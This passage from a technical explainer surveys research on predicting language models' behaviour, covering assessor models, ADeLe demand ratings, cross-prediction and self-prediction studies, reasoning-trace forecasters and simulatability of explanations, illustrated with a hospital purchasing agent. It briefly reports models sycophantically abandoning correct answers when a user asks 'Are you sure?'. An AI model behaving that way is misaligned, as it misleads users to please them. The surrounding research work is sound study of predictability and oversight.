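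### Building an assessor

The procedure has five steps, which Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, set out formally.

1. Collect tasks with known answers. The finance office takes 3,000 old offers, and its buyers mark which ones meet the hospital's instructions.
2. Run the target on every task. Record z = 1 for a correct decision and z = 0 for a wrong one.
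3. Describe each task by a list of numbers, f(p), where p is the prompt. These numbers are the task's features.
4. Train a classifier h on most of the records, adjusting it to make the total loss Σ ℓ(h(f(p)), z) as small as possible. Use a smaller set of records to choose between types of classifier.
5. Test the classifier on tasks that played no part in step 4.

The office can then get a forecast for a new offer without running the agent or knowing the right decision. The forecast is a probability, even though every record is a 0 or a 1. If 200 offers have identical features and the agent got 180 of them right, the forecast with the lowest log score across all 200 is 0.9.

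The runs in step 2 have to use the same temperature and other settings as the deployed agent.

The choice of features in step 3 matters more than the choice of classifier. The simplest features count how often each word appears in the prompt. Word2vec and FastText, two older methods, represent each word as a list of numbers and average the lists over the prompt. OpenAI's embedding model turns the whole prompt into 3,072 numbers, of which the first 1,024 were enough in the 2024 experiments. OpenAI's embeddings usually gave the best forecasts on familiar kinds of task but often did worse than Word2vec on unfamiliar ones. A developer can also skip these features and train a small language model directly on the text of the tasks, or have somebody rate how hard each task is in various respects.

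Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed introduced the idea of assessor models in their 2022 paper *Training on the test set*. Machine learning researchers normally never train a system on its test questions, because it could memorize the answers. An assessor is a different program that trains on the system's test results. Training it on results from the system's own training questions would make it too optimistic, because the system does unusually well on those questions.

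In the same year, Lexin Zhou and others showed that a small model can forecast a much larger one's success well enough to reject almost half of the larger model's failures before running it. In the GPT-3 data-conversion experiment, such a filter removed about 21% of the items before they reached the large model.

A small model can forecast another model's successes and failures because recognizing a hard task is easier than solving it. For example, a program that can't multiply could still learn that the target model usually gets products wrong when both numbers have more than six digits.

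People can make such forecasts too, and Nicholas Carlini's 2024 online challenge invited them to do so for GPT-4. In the predictable AI paper, people's forecasts scored about as well as saying 50% every time. One likely reason is that few users see a large set of graded answers from one model, which is what an assessor trains on.

### Forecasting a new model from 100 results

An ordinary assessor predicts the successes and failures of only one language model. If a hospital upgrades its model, its finance office has to run the new one on all 3,000 offers used for training and then retrain the assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to avoid this by reusing the results of earlier models.

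The "generic assessor" is a classifier h(g(m), f(p)) that takes a description of the model, g(m), and a description of the task, f(p). Developers seldom publish enough about their models to describe them by size or training data, so the researchers described each model by its results on a fixed set of 100 reference tasks, recorded as a list of zeros and ones. They trained the classifier on earlier models' results on thousands of tasks. To forecast a new model's results, they only had to run it on the 100 reference tasks.

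Describing the new task by its similarity to each reference task worked best most often. This lets the classifier learn that a model which solved a reference task tends to solve others like it.

The experiments used two collections of tests. HELM-Lite, a reduced version of Stanford's HELM benchmark, had 4,285 usable tasks and covered 30 models. KindsOfReasoning had 37,529 tasks from 22 reasoning datasets and covered 14 models, all from OpenAI. The assessor was deliberately tested on models that differed from those it was trained on. On HELM-Lite, it forecast results for Anthropic's and Meta's models after training on other developers' models. On KindsOfReasoning, it trained on models up to GPT-3.5 and forecast results for four versions of GPT-4.

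On familiar kinds of task, the generic assessor's AUROC was only slightly below that of an ordinary assessor trained on the new model's own results. The ordinary assessor needed far more of those results, 26,270 on KindsOfReasoning and 3,000 on HELM-Lite. Picking the reference tasks at random worked about as well as choosing them by grouping similar tasks or looking for hidden factors behind the models' scores.

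The forecasts transferred badly to unfamiliar kinds of task. When whole categories, such as arithmetic or legal reasoning, were held out for testing, no method was consistently best, and the AUROC was usually low. The generic assessor sometimes did worse than a version that did not use the earlier models, or one that did not use the new model's results. With randomly chosen reference tasks, its AUROC on arithmetic was below 0.4, worse than guessing.

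A score below 0.5 means that the assessor tends to rank failures above successes. This can happen when a pattern it learned reverses. Suppose the agent did badly on long emails in the hospital's records because most of them came from suppliers with complicated discounts. The hospital then starts buying laboratory equipment. Long emails about equipment spell out every term, and the agent does best on those. An assessor that learned to predict failure on long emails will now rank the offers in nearly reverse order.

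Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the low scores may arise because embeddings don't capture what makes a task hard in general, or because randomness in language models limits how predictable they are. The first explanation fits better with later work using different features. Randomness seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the team ran every model at temperature 0, which leaves little randomness, and even assessors that had seen a target's results on tens of thousands of tasks did badly on some new categories.

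### Rating what a task demands

In place of embeddings, Zhou and colleagues use ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which rates each task on 18 scales.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modeling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
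| Knowledge (5) | Everyday knowledge, applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the task is, how long a competent person needs for it |

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. As a rule of thumb, roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a task at level l, which means one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. Formally, a task is at level l if l is the lowest number for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people include somebody who solves it. (The paper prints "highest", but larger groups are always more likely to include a solver, so only "lowest" makes sense.)

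The levels don't always follow this rule. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The study suggests level 4 for this test on modeling other minds, which would mean that about one person in a thousand can answer it, when nearly all adults can. The study leaves proper calibration of the scales to future work. The error matters little for forecasting, because a classifier only needs consistent ratings, but it matters for comparing a level 4 on one scale with a level 4 on another.

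GPT-4o rated 16,108 tasks on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings, using a rubric for each scale with three example tasks per level. To check the ratings, five of the study's authors rated 50 tasks per scale and discussed their larger disagreements to reach a consensus. Agreement between GPT-4o and this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. The human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 tasks on one scale, so producing all the ratings by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

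The tasks come from 20 benchmarks, most of them published at AI conferences in 2024. The researchers started with 21,996 tasks and removed about 27% of them for doubtful answer keys, ambiguous wording or answers that two language models graded differently. This makes the labels cleaner, but assessors used in practice will also be given ambiguous tasks, and the results may not hold for those.

### Demand profiles and ability profiles

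The ratings give each benchmark a demand profile, which shows how its tasks spread over the levels of each scale. A model's results on the rated tasks give it an ability profile. To measure ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the tasks at each level on which no other scale has a higher rating, so that this scale is probably the main source of difficulty. They then fit a curve to the success rates:

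P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − θ)))

Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve and θ is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on natural sciences. If k were 1, it would succeed on 79% of tasks at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

Unlike an average score, an ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural science tasks right. Repeating the 699 hardest tasks 500 times would have lowered its average below 40% but left its ability at 4.3. Abilities above 5 are less reliable because there are hardly any tasks at that level. They come from extending the curve, which the researchers fix at a success rate of zero at level 20.

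A model's ability profile and a benchmark's demand profile together let someone guess how the model will do on the benchmark before running it. A small reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, demands 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model gets 90.5% of the set right. In the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems also meant to test mathematical reasoning, the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3% right. The study's four research questions do not include whether people forecast better with the profiles.

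### How well the demand ratings forecast

For each of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, the researchers trained three assessors.

- The demand-based assessor is a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, and its only inputs are the 19 numbers for each task.
- The embedding-based assessor is also a random forest, but its inputs are averaged word embeddings from GloVe, a method of the same generation as Word2vec.
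- The fine-tuned assessor is Llama 3.1 8B, trained further on the text of the tasks to predict success.

They tested the assessors on tasks similar to those in training, then on kinds of task missing from training, and then on entire benchmarks missing from training. The table gives averages over the 15 targets, with more weight on targets with higher task accuracy.

| | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
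|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| AUROC, new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, familiar tasks | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Calibration error, new tasks | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Calibration error, new benchmarks | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, a random forest using the 19 ratings did as well as a language model given the text of every question. The random forest trained in four seconds, while the language model needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each target. On new benchmarks, the ratings were clearly better and the GloVe embeddings were useless. GloVe is an old method, so modern embeddings might have done better, although the 2024 experiments give little reason to expect much improvement.

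The AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks probably overstates how well the assessor distinguishes tasks within a benchmark. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on one about dates, so an assessor can raise its AUROC a lot just by identifying a task's benchmark. Suppose a model gets 95% of the tasks right in one benchmark and 30% in another of the same size. An assessor that forecasts 0.95 for every task in the first and 0.30 for every task in the second has an AUROC of 0.85, even though it gives all tasks in the same benchmark the same forecast.

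The hospital would run into this problem because its offers are all short emails with a price, a quantity and a delivery date, so GPT-4o would give most of them nearly the same ratings. An assessor that used only those ratings would give nearly the same forecast for every offer. The finance office would learn only the agent's overall success rate, which it could have measured without an assessor.

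The results are also weaker for reasoning models. The demand-based assessor's AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and for all six reasoning models in the study it was between 0.68 and 0.73 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard tasks and the small overlap between the benchmarks' demands. They expect that a wider set of tasks would raise the AUROC on new benchmarks to the level on familiar ones, but this is still a hypothesis. The strongest model in the study got 84% of the tasks right, and current models would presumably do better, which leaves even fewer failures for an assessor to learn from.

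The four-second training time also leaves out the compute needed to rate new tasks. If GPT-4o rates each of the 18 scales separately and uses its full allowance of 1,000 tokens per scale, one forecast takes 18,000 tokens. The study capped most targets' answers at 2,000 tokens, so forecasting an answer could take more tokens than generating it. Using fewer scales would reduce the total, and Zhou and colleagues report comparable results with six. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, also rated tasks about as well as GPT-4o, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was noticeably worse.

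### Models stronger than those on record

Methods that use results from earlier models assume that the new model resembles them. This assumption fails when the new model is stronger. If every earlier model got a question wrong, these methods will tend to predict that the new one will too.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods forecast a model's total score from its answers to a few of the questions, which is easier than forecasting each answer. Fitting a regression to a random sample of questions beat most of the methods that chose their questions carefully. All the methods relied on similarity between models, and their forecasts got markedly worse for models stronger than those whose past results they used. For these stronger models, few methods beat the simplest estimate, the model's average score on the sampled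 questions.

The paper's own estimator, augmented inverse propensity weighting, corrects the forecast with the new model's actual results. With a random sample, its simplest form is

estimate = (average forecast over all questions) + (average of result minus forecast over the sampled questions)

Suppose forecasts based on earlier models' results predict that a new model will get 60% of a test right. On a sample of 100 questions, the forecasts average 58% but the model gets 74%. The estimator adds this difference to the original forecast, giving 60 + (74 − 58) = 76%. It was consistently more accurate than the plain sample average, including for stronger models, but the gains were modest and depended on how similar the models were.

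The generic assessor's good results on GPT-4 need not contradict this, even though all its training data came from weaker models, because AUROC only measures ranking. An assessor could rank the tasks correctly but give GPT-4 a 50% chance on tasks where it succeeds 80% of the time. This underestimate would not affect the AUROC, but it would make a forecast of the total score far too low. A finance office that relied on the assessor would send too many offers to human reviewers.

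Later work has mostly tried to get more information from the same records. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, compare the text of models' answers. They embed each model's answers to a few questions, measure the distances between them, and place the models on a map where similar ones are close together. They then forecast a new model's score from its position on the map. The table shows the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the records contain no models from the new model's family.

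| | Average score of earlier models | Own score on 1 question | Map, 1 question | Own score on 64 questions | Map, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 0.093 | 0.462 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Medical exam | 0.131 | 0.429 | 0.117 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Translation | 0.049 | 0.144 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Mathematics | 0.234 | 0.353 | 0.147 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

With one question, the map looks far better than the model's own score, but on legal reasoning nearly all of the gain comes from forecasting something close to the earlier models' average. With 64 questions, the map's advantage is small, and in mathematics grading the answers works better.

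Helm and colleagues also prove that, given enough earlier models, a forecast from the nearest model on the map will be more accurate than one from the new model's own score on the sampled questions. The proof assumes that similar models have similar scores and that the earlier models will eventually include some very close to the new one. The second assumption fails for a model stronger than all earlier ones. Leaving out one model family at a time doesn't test this case, because the omitted family may not be the strongest.

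*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing scores for 133 benchmarks and estimates how reliable each forecast is, using signals such as disagreement between predictors. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends the map method to records in which the models answered different questions.

### Agents on long tasks

ADeLe's battery contains few tasks that resemble an agent's work. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones because automatic graders can't judge them reliably, and they say that evaluating agents may require better graders.

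Long tasks also make the records expensive. If the purchasing agent uses 10,000 output tokens per offer at $20 per million, 3,000 graded runs cost $600. If an agent uses a million output tokens to negotiate a yearly contract, the same number of runs would cost $60,000, not including input tokens or grading.

The assessor also has less information when predicting an agent's outcome, because it reads the task before the agent starts and the result may depend on later events, such as a supplier's reply or a software error. It could still predict well if it can estimate how long the task is, since errors accumulate over the steps. ADeLe's rating of how long a competent person needs for a task may help with this estimate.

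Zhou and colleagues trained their assessors to forecast only success, but the five steps would also work for forecasting an agent's choices if z recorded whether the agent accepted each offer. The finance office could then use what the agent did with its 3,000 offers, without needing to know the right decision for any of them.

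## Training one model to predict another's answers

Cross-prediction trains a second language model on records of the target model's behavior, then uses it to forecast what the target will do from the full text of a new prompt. An assessor forecasts only whether the target will be right, using a short list of numbers that describe each task. An untrained surrogate gives its own answer as the forecast, without learning from the target's past answers.

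The procedure has four steps, shown here for the hospital's purchasing agent.

1. Collect answers. The finance office runs the agent on several thousand old offers and saves the replies.
2. Turn each reply into a question about one of its properties. For example, "Suppose you received an offer of 500 cases of gloves at $94 a case. Would you accept?" has the answer "yes". Other questions could ask whether the reply names a rival supplier, or what its first word is.
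3. Fine-tune a second model on these pairs of questions and answers. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new examples, which adjusts its weights.
4. Test the second model on kinds of prompt that were absent from step 3, and compare its hit rate with that of always giving the commonest answer to each type of question.

### The first systematic test

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this method to find out whether language models have knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. For each target model, they compared a cross-trained model's predictions with the target's own predictions of how it would respond to a prompt it wasn't currently answering.

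The training prompts came from six datasets and included Wikipedia sentences to finish, lists of countries or colors to continue, science questions, and choices about seeking wealth or power. The test prompts came from six different datasets, including lists of animals, sentences from stories, exam questions and dilemmas about short-term gain. Both sets used the same types of questions about properties of the model's answer, such as what its second character would be, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would pick the wealth-seeking option. Each predictor trained on about 30,000 examples and had to answer without a chain of thought.

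Training a model to predict itself slightly changes how it behaves. The researchers therefore first trained Llama 70B on its own answers, then trained GPT-4o on the answers of that trained version. This gave GPT-4o a small advantage, because its examples came from the exact version of Llama it had to predict.

GPT-4o had a hit rate of only 31.8% when predicting Llama, compared with 48.5% for Llama predicting itself. Llama had a hit rate of 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o, compared with 49.4% for GPT-4o predicting itself. General ability can't explain both results, because GPT-4o was the stronger model but predicted Llama less accurately than Llama did. For the older GPT-3.5, self-prediction was ahead by only 0.8 percentage points.

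These hit rates are averages over very different questions. A random guess at whether a number is even has a 50% chance of being right, but a random guess at a character has a much smaller chance. It is therefore more informative to compare hit rates with the baseline of always guessing the most common answer than to look at the raw percentages. Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as this baseline, and GPT-4o's hit rate on itself was 32.6%. A cross-trained model with a hit rate in the low thirties had probably learned little about its particular target.

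More training examples didn't help much. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Its accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers leveled off at about 36.2% with 20,000 examples, while GPT-4 predicted its own answers with 49.6% accuracy. Randomness in the targets' answers can't explain much of the shortfall, because they answered at temperature 0. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model is the simpler way to find out what it would do on such tasks.

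They also tested whether the forecasts matched the target's probabilities by sampling 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1 and measuring the average gap between the forecast and actual probabilities. For the second character of Llama's answers to the animal lists, the gap was 23.0 percentage points for untrained models, 21.3 for the cross-trained model and 8.7 for Llama itself. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each question, so Llama could not have learned the probabilities from them.

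Llama had a clear advantage over the other model in predicting the first word or second character of its own answers, which depend on exact wording. Its predictions of which option it would choose were not clearly better calibrated than the other model's, and these are more relevant to a supplier who wants to forecast a decision.

### Tendencies and long answers

Language models sometimes sycophantically abandon an answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted whether Llama would do so with a hit rate of 76.5%, about the same as Llama's 74.5% when predicting itself. The baseline was 50%.

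A likely reason is that backing down is a broad tendency, which a model can learn from examples without reproducing the target's exact words. Similarly, if the purchasing agent nearly always refuses offers with vague delivery dates, an outsider may be able to learn that rule from its records.

Even when forecasting their own behavior, models could not reliably predict the length of a text they would write, the name of a story's main character, or whether a movie review would be positive. Most did no better than a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, so the researchers left these questions out of the comparison between self-prediction and cross-prediction.

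Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer, then working out the property the question asks about. This is feasible for a one-word answer, but a model can't compose a whole review internally before producing its first token. If this explanation is right, agents that reason at length before deciding should also be hard to predict in one step. The purchasing agent's decision is a single word, but in a borderline case it may depend on thousands of tokens of reasoning.

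### Does similarity explain the gap?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model might predict itself best simply because no other model resembles it as closely. They point out that Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity. This omission matters because Binder's team deliberately chose pairs of models that behaved differently.

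Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights, so they were close to being twins. The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways:

- directly, by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences
- by prompting, with a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

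They then checked how well model A's prompted answers matched model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If models have special access to themselves, a model's answers should match its own preferences better than similarity alone would predict.

One model's answers matched another's preferences better the more alike the two models were, but there was no extra gain when a model was paired with itself. On grammar, a model's answers did not match its own preferences better than a near-identical model's by a statistically significant margin. A second experiment, on which word best continues a text, gave the same result.

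This finding contradicts Binder's results less directly than it seems to. Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models, and Binder's models were also poor at predicting themselves before fine-tuning. The grammar correlations were also weak, at most 0.25, so a small advantage would be hard to detect. Song and colleagues describe their finding as a null result and say that results might differ in other settings, such as with larger closed models.

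Binder's figures are weak evidence against the similarity explanation. If similarity mattered a great deal, GPT-4o should have predicted GPT-4, another OpenAI model, much better than it predicted Llama, but its hit rates were 36.2% for GPT-4 and 35.2% for Llama. The evidence is weak because models from the same developer don't necessarily give similar answers, and the two targets may not have been equally easy to predict.

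A better test, which neither study ran, would fine-tune a twin of the target on the target's answers. If the twin predicted those answers as well as the target did, similarity would be enough to explain the gap. If it did much worse, the target would have to be using something specific to itself.

Other researchers have found evidence for both explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), fine-tuned models explained themselves better than other models did, including more capable ones, but explanations also improved as the explaining model became more similar to the model it explained. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a language model does model itself better than others do, because it has access to its own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show it is aware of its own processing. On some other tasks,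 later studies have found no consistent advantage for self-prediction.

Someone building an outside predictor doesn't need to settle this question, since under either explanation the best model to start from is the target itself or one very close to it. Outsiders can sometimes fine-tune the target even when its weights are private, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Binder and colleagues trained their OpenAI models this way.

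### Asking a stronger model to imitate a weaker one

Training on records would be unnecessary if a strong model could imitate a weaker one when asked. An independent researcher tested this in a one-day experiment in 2026, using GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model as imitators. The weaker models were older and widely discussed, so the imitators might have learned about them from public text.

GPT-4o chose a wrong option on 105 multiple-choice math questions. GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong option on 24 of them when answering normally and on 52 when prompted to consider GPT-4o's likely errors before answering.

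This is a large increase, but most of it doesn't seem to come from knowledge of GPT-4o in particular. The researcher also tried changing only the name of the model to imitate. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer under both names on 197 of the 211 questions where the two named models had answered differently, and Claude Opus did so on 202 of 209. The imitators could apparently act like a weaker model in general, but not like a specific one.

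The count of 52 also leaves out the questions that GPT-4o got right. An instruction to think about errors could make GPT-5.4 choose wrong options more often on those questions too. If it lost 28 matches there, that would cancel the 28 extra matches and leave the hit rate unchanged.

A test on an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, shows how a score can improve without better knowledge of the target. The imitation prompt reduced the divergence between Qwen's probabilities and the weaker model's from 0.757 to 0.575, but the two models' top choices agreed on 56.0% of questions before and 56.2% after. Making all of Qwen's original probabilities less confident by the same rule reduced the divergence almost as much, to 0.576. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the prompt making Qwen less confident.

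Imitation becomes even harder if the weaker model can reason before answering. Claude Haiku 3 got 37.6% of the math questions right without reasoning and 84.8% with it. GPT-5.4 got 74.4% right without reasoning, so it could not reproduce all the answers Haiku got right with reasoning. A predictor may therefore need to reason to forecast an agent that reasons, even if the agent runs on a weaker model.

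### Forecasting from one reasoning trace

Levy and colleagues take a different approach to models that reason at length. They let the target run once and train a forecaster to read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. From this single run, the forecaster estimates how the target would behave in other runs. It makes two kinds of forecast:

- Rerun consistency is the chance that the target will give the same answer again on the same prompt.
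- Counterfactual sensitivity is how much the answer depends on one part of the prompt, such as a sentence or a piece of evidence.

The labels come from running the target, so nobody has to mark any answers. For rerun consistency, the researchers ran the target ten times on each prompt at temperature 0.6. If n runs gave a usable answer and c of them gave the same answer as the run in question, the label is

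(c − 1) / (n − 1)

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts an offer in nine runs out of ten. Each accepting run gets a label of 8/9, or 0.89, and the declining run gets 0.

For counterfactual sensitivity, they deleted one part of the prompt and ran the target ten more times. If the original answer appeared in a share r of the first runs and a share r′ of the new ones, the label is

(r − r′) / r

with negative values set to zero. If deleting the delivery date reduces acceptances from 90% of runs to 30%, the label for that sentence is 0.67. The researchers kept only prompts on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed, so that a change in the answers was unlikely to be mere noise.

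The forecaster starts as a copy of the target with a small added network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the whole copy. For counterfactual sensitivity, the researchers repeat the prompt after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so it can use the reasoning and answer when processing the repeated prompt, but not when processing the original.

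The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and the second was the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. Some prompts required judging whether a claim agreed with evidence from Wikipedia, and others whether a statement followed from a set of rules. OLMo also received math problems.

The researchers compared the forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs but were not trained on the target. They tried three prompts for each of these two models and kept the best one. They also tested simple signals from inside the target, using the probability of its final answer to predict rerun consistency and the answer's attention to each part of the prompt to predict counterfactual sensitivity.

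The scores are Spearman correlations, which compare how two lists rank the same items. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | OLMo, counterfactual | OLMo, rerun | Qwen, counterfactual | Qwen, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Signal inside the target | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

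The trained forecaster was ahead in every overall comparison, and each of its forecasts took less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that the commercial models used. On OLMo, its lead was small in counterfactual sensitivity and large in rerun consistency. The rerun consistency lead came mostly from the logic questions, where the forecaster scored 0.63, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.07 for Claude. Claude was slightly ahead on the Wikipedia claims, with 0.61 against the forecaster's 0.58, and all three did badly on the math problems.

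Like AUROC, rank correlation ignores calibration, so the finance office would have to check that separately before relying on the forecaster's probabilities.

### What the forecaster learned

Levy and colleagues retrained the forecaster without parts of its input. Removing the reasoning lowered its score for rerun consistency from 0.57 to 0.32. Its score for counterfactual sensitivity hardly changed, from 0.723 to 0.714, as long as the second copy of the prompt stayed in place, so the prompt and the answer alone were apparently enough to predict which evidence mattered. They nevertheless conclude that removing the reasoning substantially hurts both kinds of forecast.

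A forecaster that read only the prompt scored 0.35 on rerun consistency, slightly better than either commercial model did when given the full run. It is the most useful version for forecasting before the target runs, but training it still requires records of earlier runs.

The researchers also conclude that the forecaster has to start from the target's own weights. Starting from random weights reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.53 on counterfactual sensitivity and from 0.57 to 0.48 on rerun consistency. But a model with random weights hasn't learned any language, so the comparison doesn't show whether the forecaster needs the target's weights or just those of any trained model. Starting from a different trained model would have tested this, and would also have helped with the dispute over similarity.

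The forecasts transferred poorly to new kinds of task. The researchers trained a forecaster on two of the three datasets and tested it on the third, before and after some further training on it.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Counterfactual, before | Counterfactual, after | Rerun, before | Rerun, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Logic | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
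| Math problems | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Before the extra training, the forecaster scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6 in five of the six cases. Claude needed no examples from the target, so it would have been the better choice for an unfamiliar task. The forecaster did better when the task changed less. Once trained on other claims from the Wikipedia dataset, it beat both commercial models on claims about numbers without further training, although its rerun score was only 0.31.

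A forecaster already trained on counterfactual sensitivity also adapted to a related question, whether the target would have answered differently without a hint from the user. After further training on this question, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for Claude and 0.73 for a forecaster trained on hints from scratch. The test covered two kinds of hint that were absent from the training data.

### Keeping the records up to date

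A cross-trained model learns how the target behaved when the records were collected. Binder and colleagues tested whether a target's self-predictions would change along with its behavior. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%.

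An outside predictor cannot adjust in a comparable way. As with an assessor, somebody has to retrain it whenever the hospital changes the model or the agent's instructions. Its hit rate on the old records stays the same after such a change, so its owner has to keep testing it on recent decisions.

New records are expensive for an agent that reasons at length. Levy and colleagues used 4,500 prompts for rerun consistency, which took about 45,000 runs. That many runs of the purchasing agent would cost $9,000 at $0.20 each. Counterfactual sensitivity costs more per offer, because an email with five sentences needs ten runs for the original and ten for each deletion, or $12 in all. Collecting the records could be worthwhile for a hospital that processes tens of thousands of offers, since it pays for them once and each later forecast is almost free.

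The supplier can't order these runs without the hospital's full prompt, so its only records are the decisions it has received. Binder and colleagues tested training sets of 1,000 to 30,000 examples. A supplier that has sent the hospital forty offers has far fewer, and would probably learn more by running an untrained surrogate on those offers and correcting for the differences between the surrogate's decisions and the hospital's.

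## Self-predictions and explanations as evidence for a predictor

A target's own statements are often the easiest evidence about it to get. The supplier could email the hospital's purchasing agent to ask why it declined the last offer, or whether it would accept 500 cases at $97. The replies are useful only if they improve the supplier's forecasts. Several studies from 2026 reached conflicting results on whether such statements improve forecasts, and on whether a target has any information about itself that an outsider with the same records lacks.

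### Simulatability

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's behavior from knowledge of the model. The usual test is to change a question slightly and have the observer predict the model's new answer.

Suppose the agent declines gloves at $99 a case with delivery in "about two weeks", and the supplier considers promising delivery in ten days. If the supplier knows only that the agent declined, it can't tell whether the price or the date was the obstacle. But if the agent explained that the date was too vague, the supplier would predict that the agent would accept the new offer. The supplier can then test the explanation by sending that offer.

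Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this test into a score. A predictor sees the original question, the target's answer and the changed question, and forecasts the target's new answer. It then forecasts again after reading the target's explanation. The simulatability gain is the rise in hit rate, H. The normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, divides this by the room for improvement:

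NSG = (H_with − H_without) / (1 − H_without)

If explanations raise the predictor's hit rate from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points and the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the predictor makes 30% fewer errors. NSG is a skill score with the predictor's unaided forecasts as the baseline. It is negative when explanations lower the hit rate.

### Explanations of yes/no decisions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes/no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each changed question came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Five language models acted as predictors on 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions.

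Explanations from every target raised the predictors' average hit rate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. For GPT-5.2, the hit rate rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 0.35. Randomness in the targets limits how high NSG can go. Based on many reruns of Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would reach an estimated NSG of only 0.78. The NSG for Qwen3-32B was 0.36, nearly half of that maximum.

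The gain from explanations also depends on the predictor. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's hit rate as a predictor rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2% on a smaller sample. Gemini predicted better without explanations than Qwen did with them, so a supplier with a weak predictor might gain more from replacing it than from asking for explanations.

Some of the gain came from fewer false forecasts of change. When the target's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly forecast a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. A predictor could probably also reduce these errors by checking past records to see how often small changes to the input alter the answer. However, Mayne and colleagues report that their conclusions held with other baselines.

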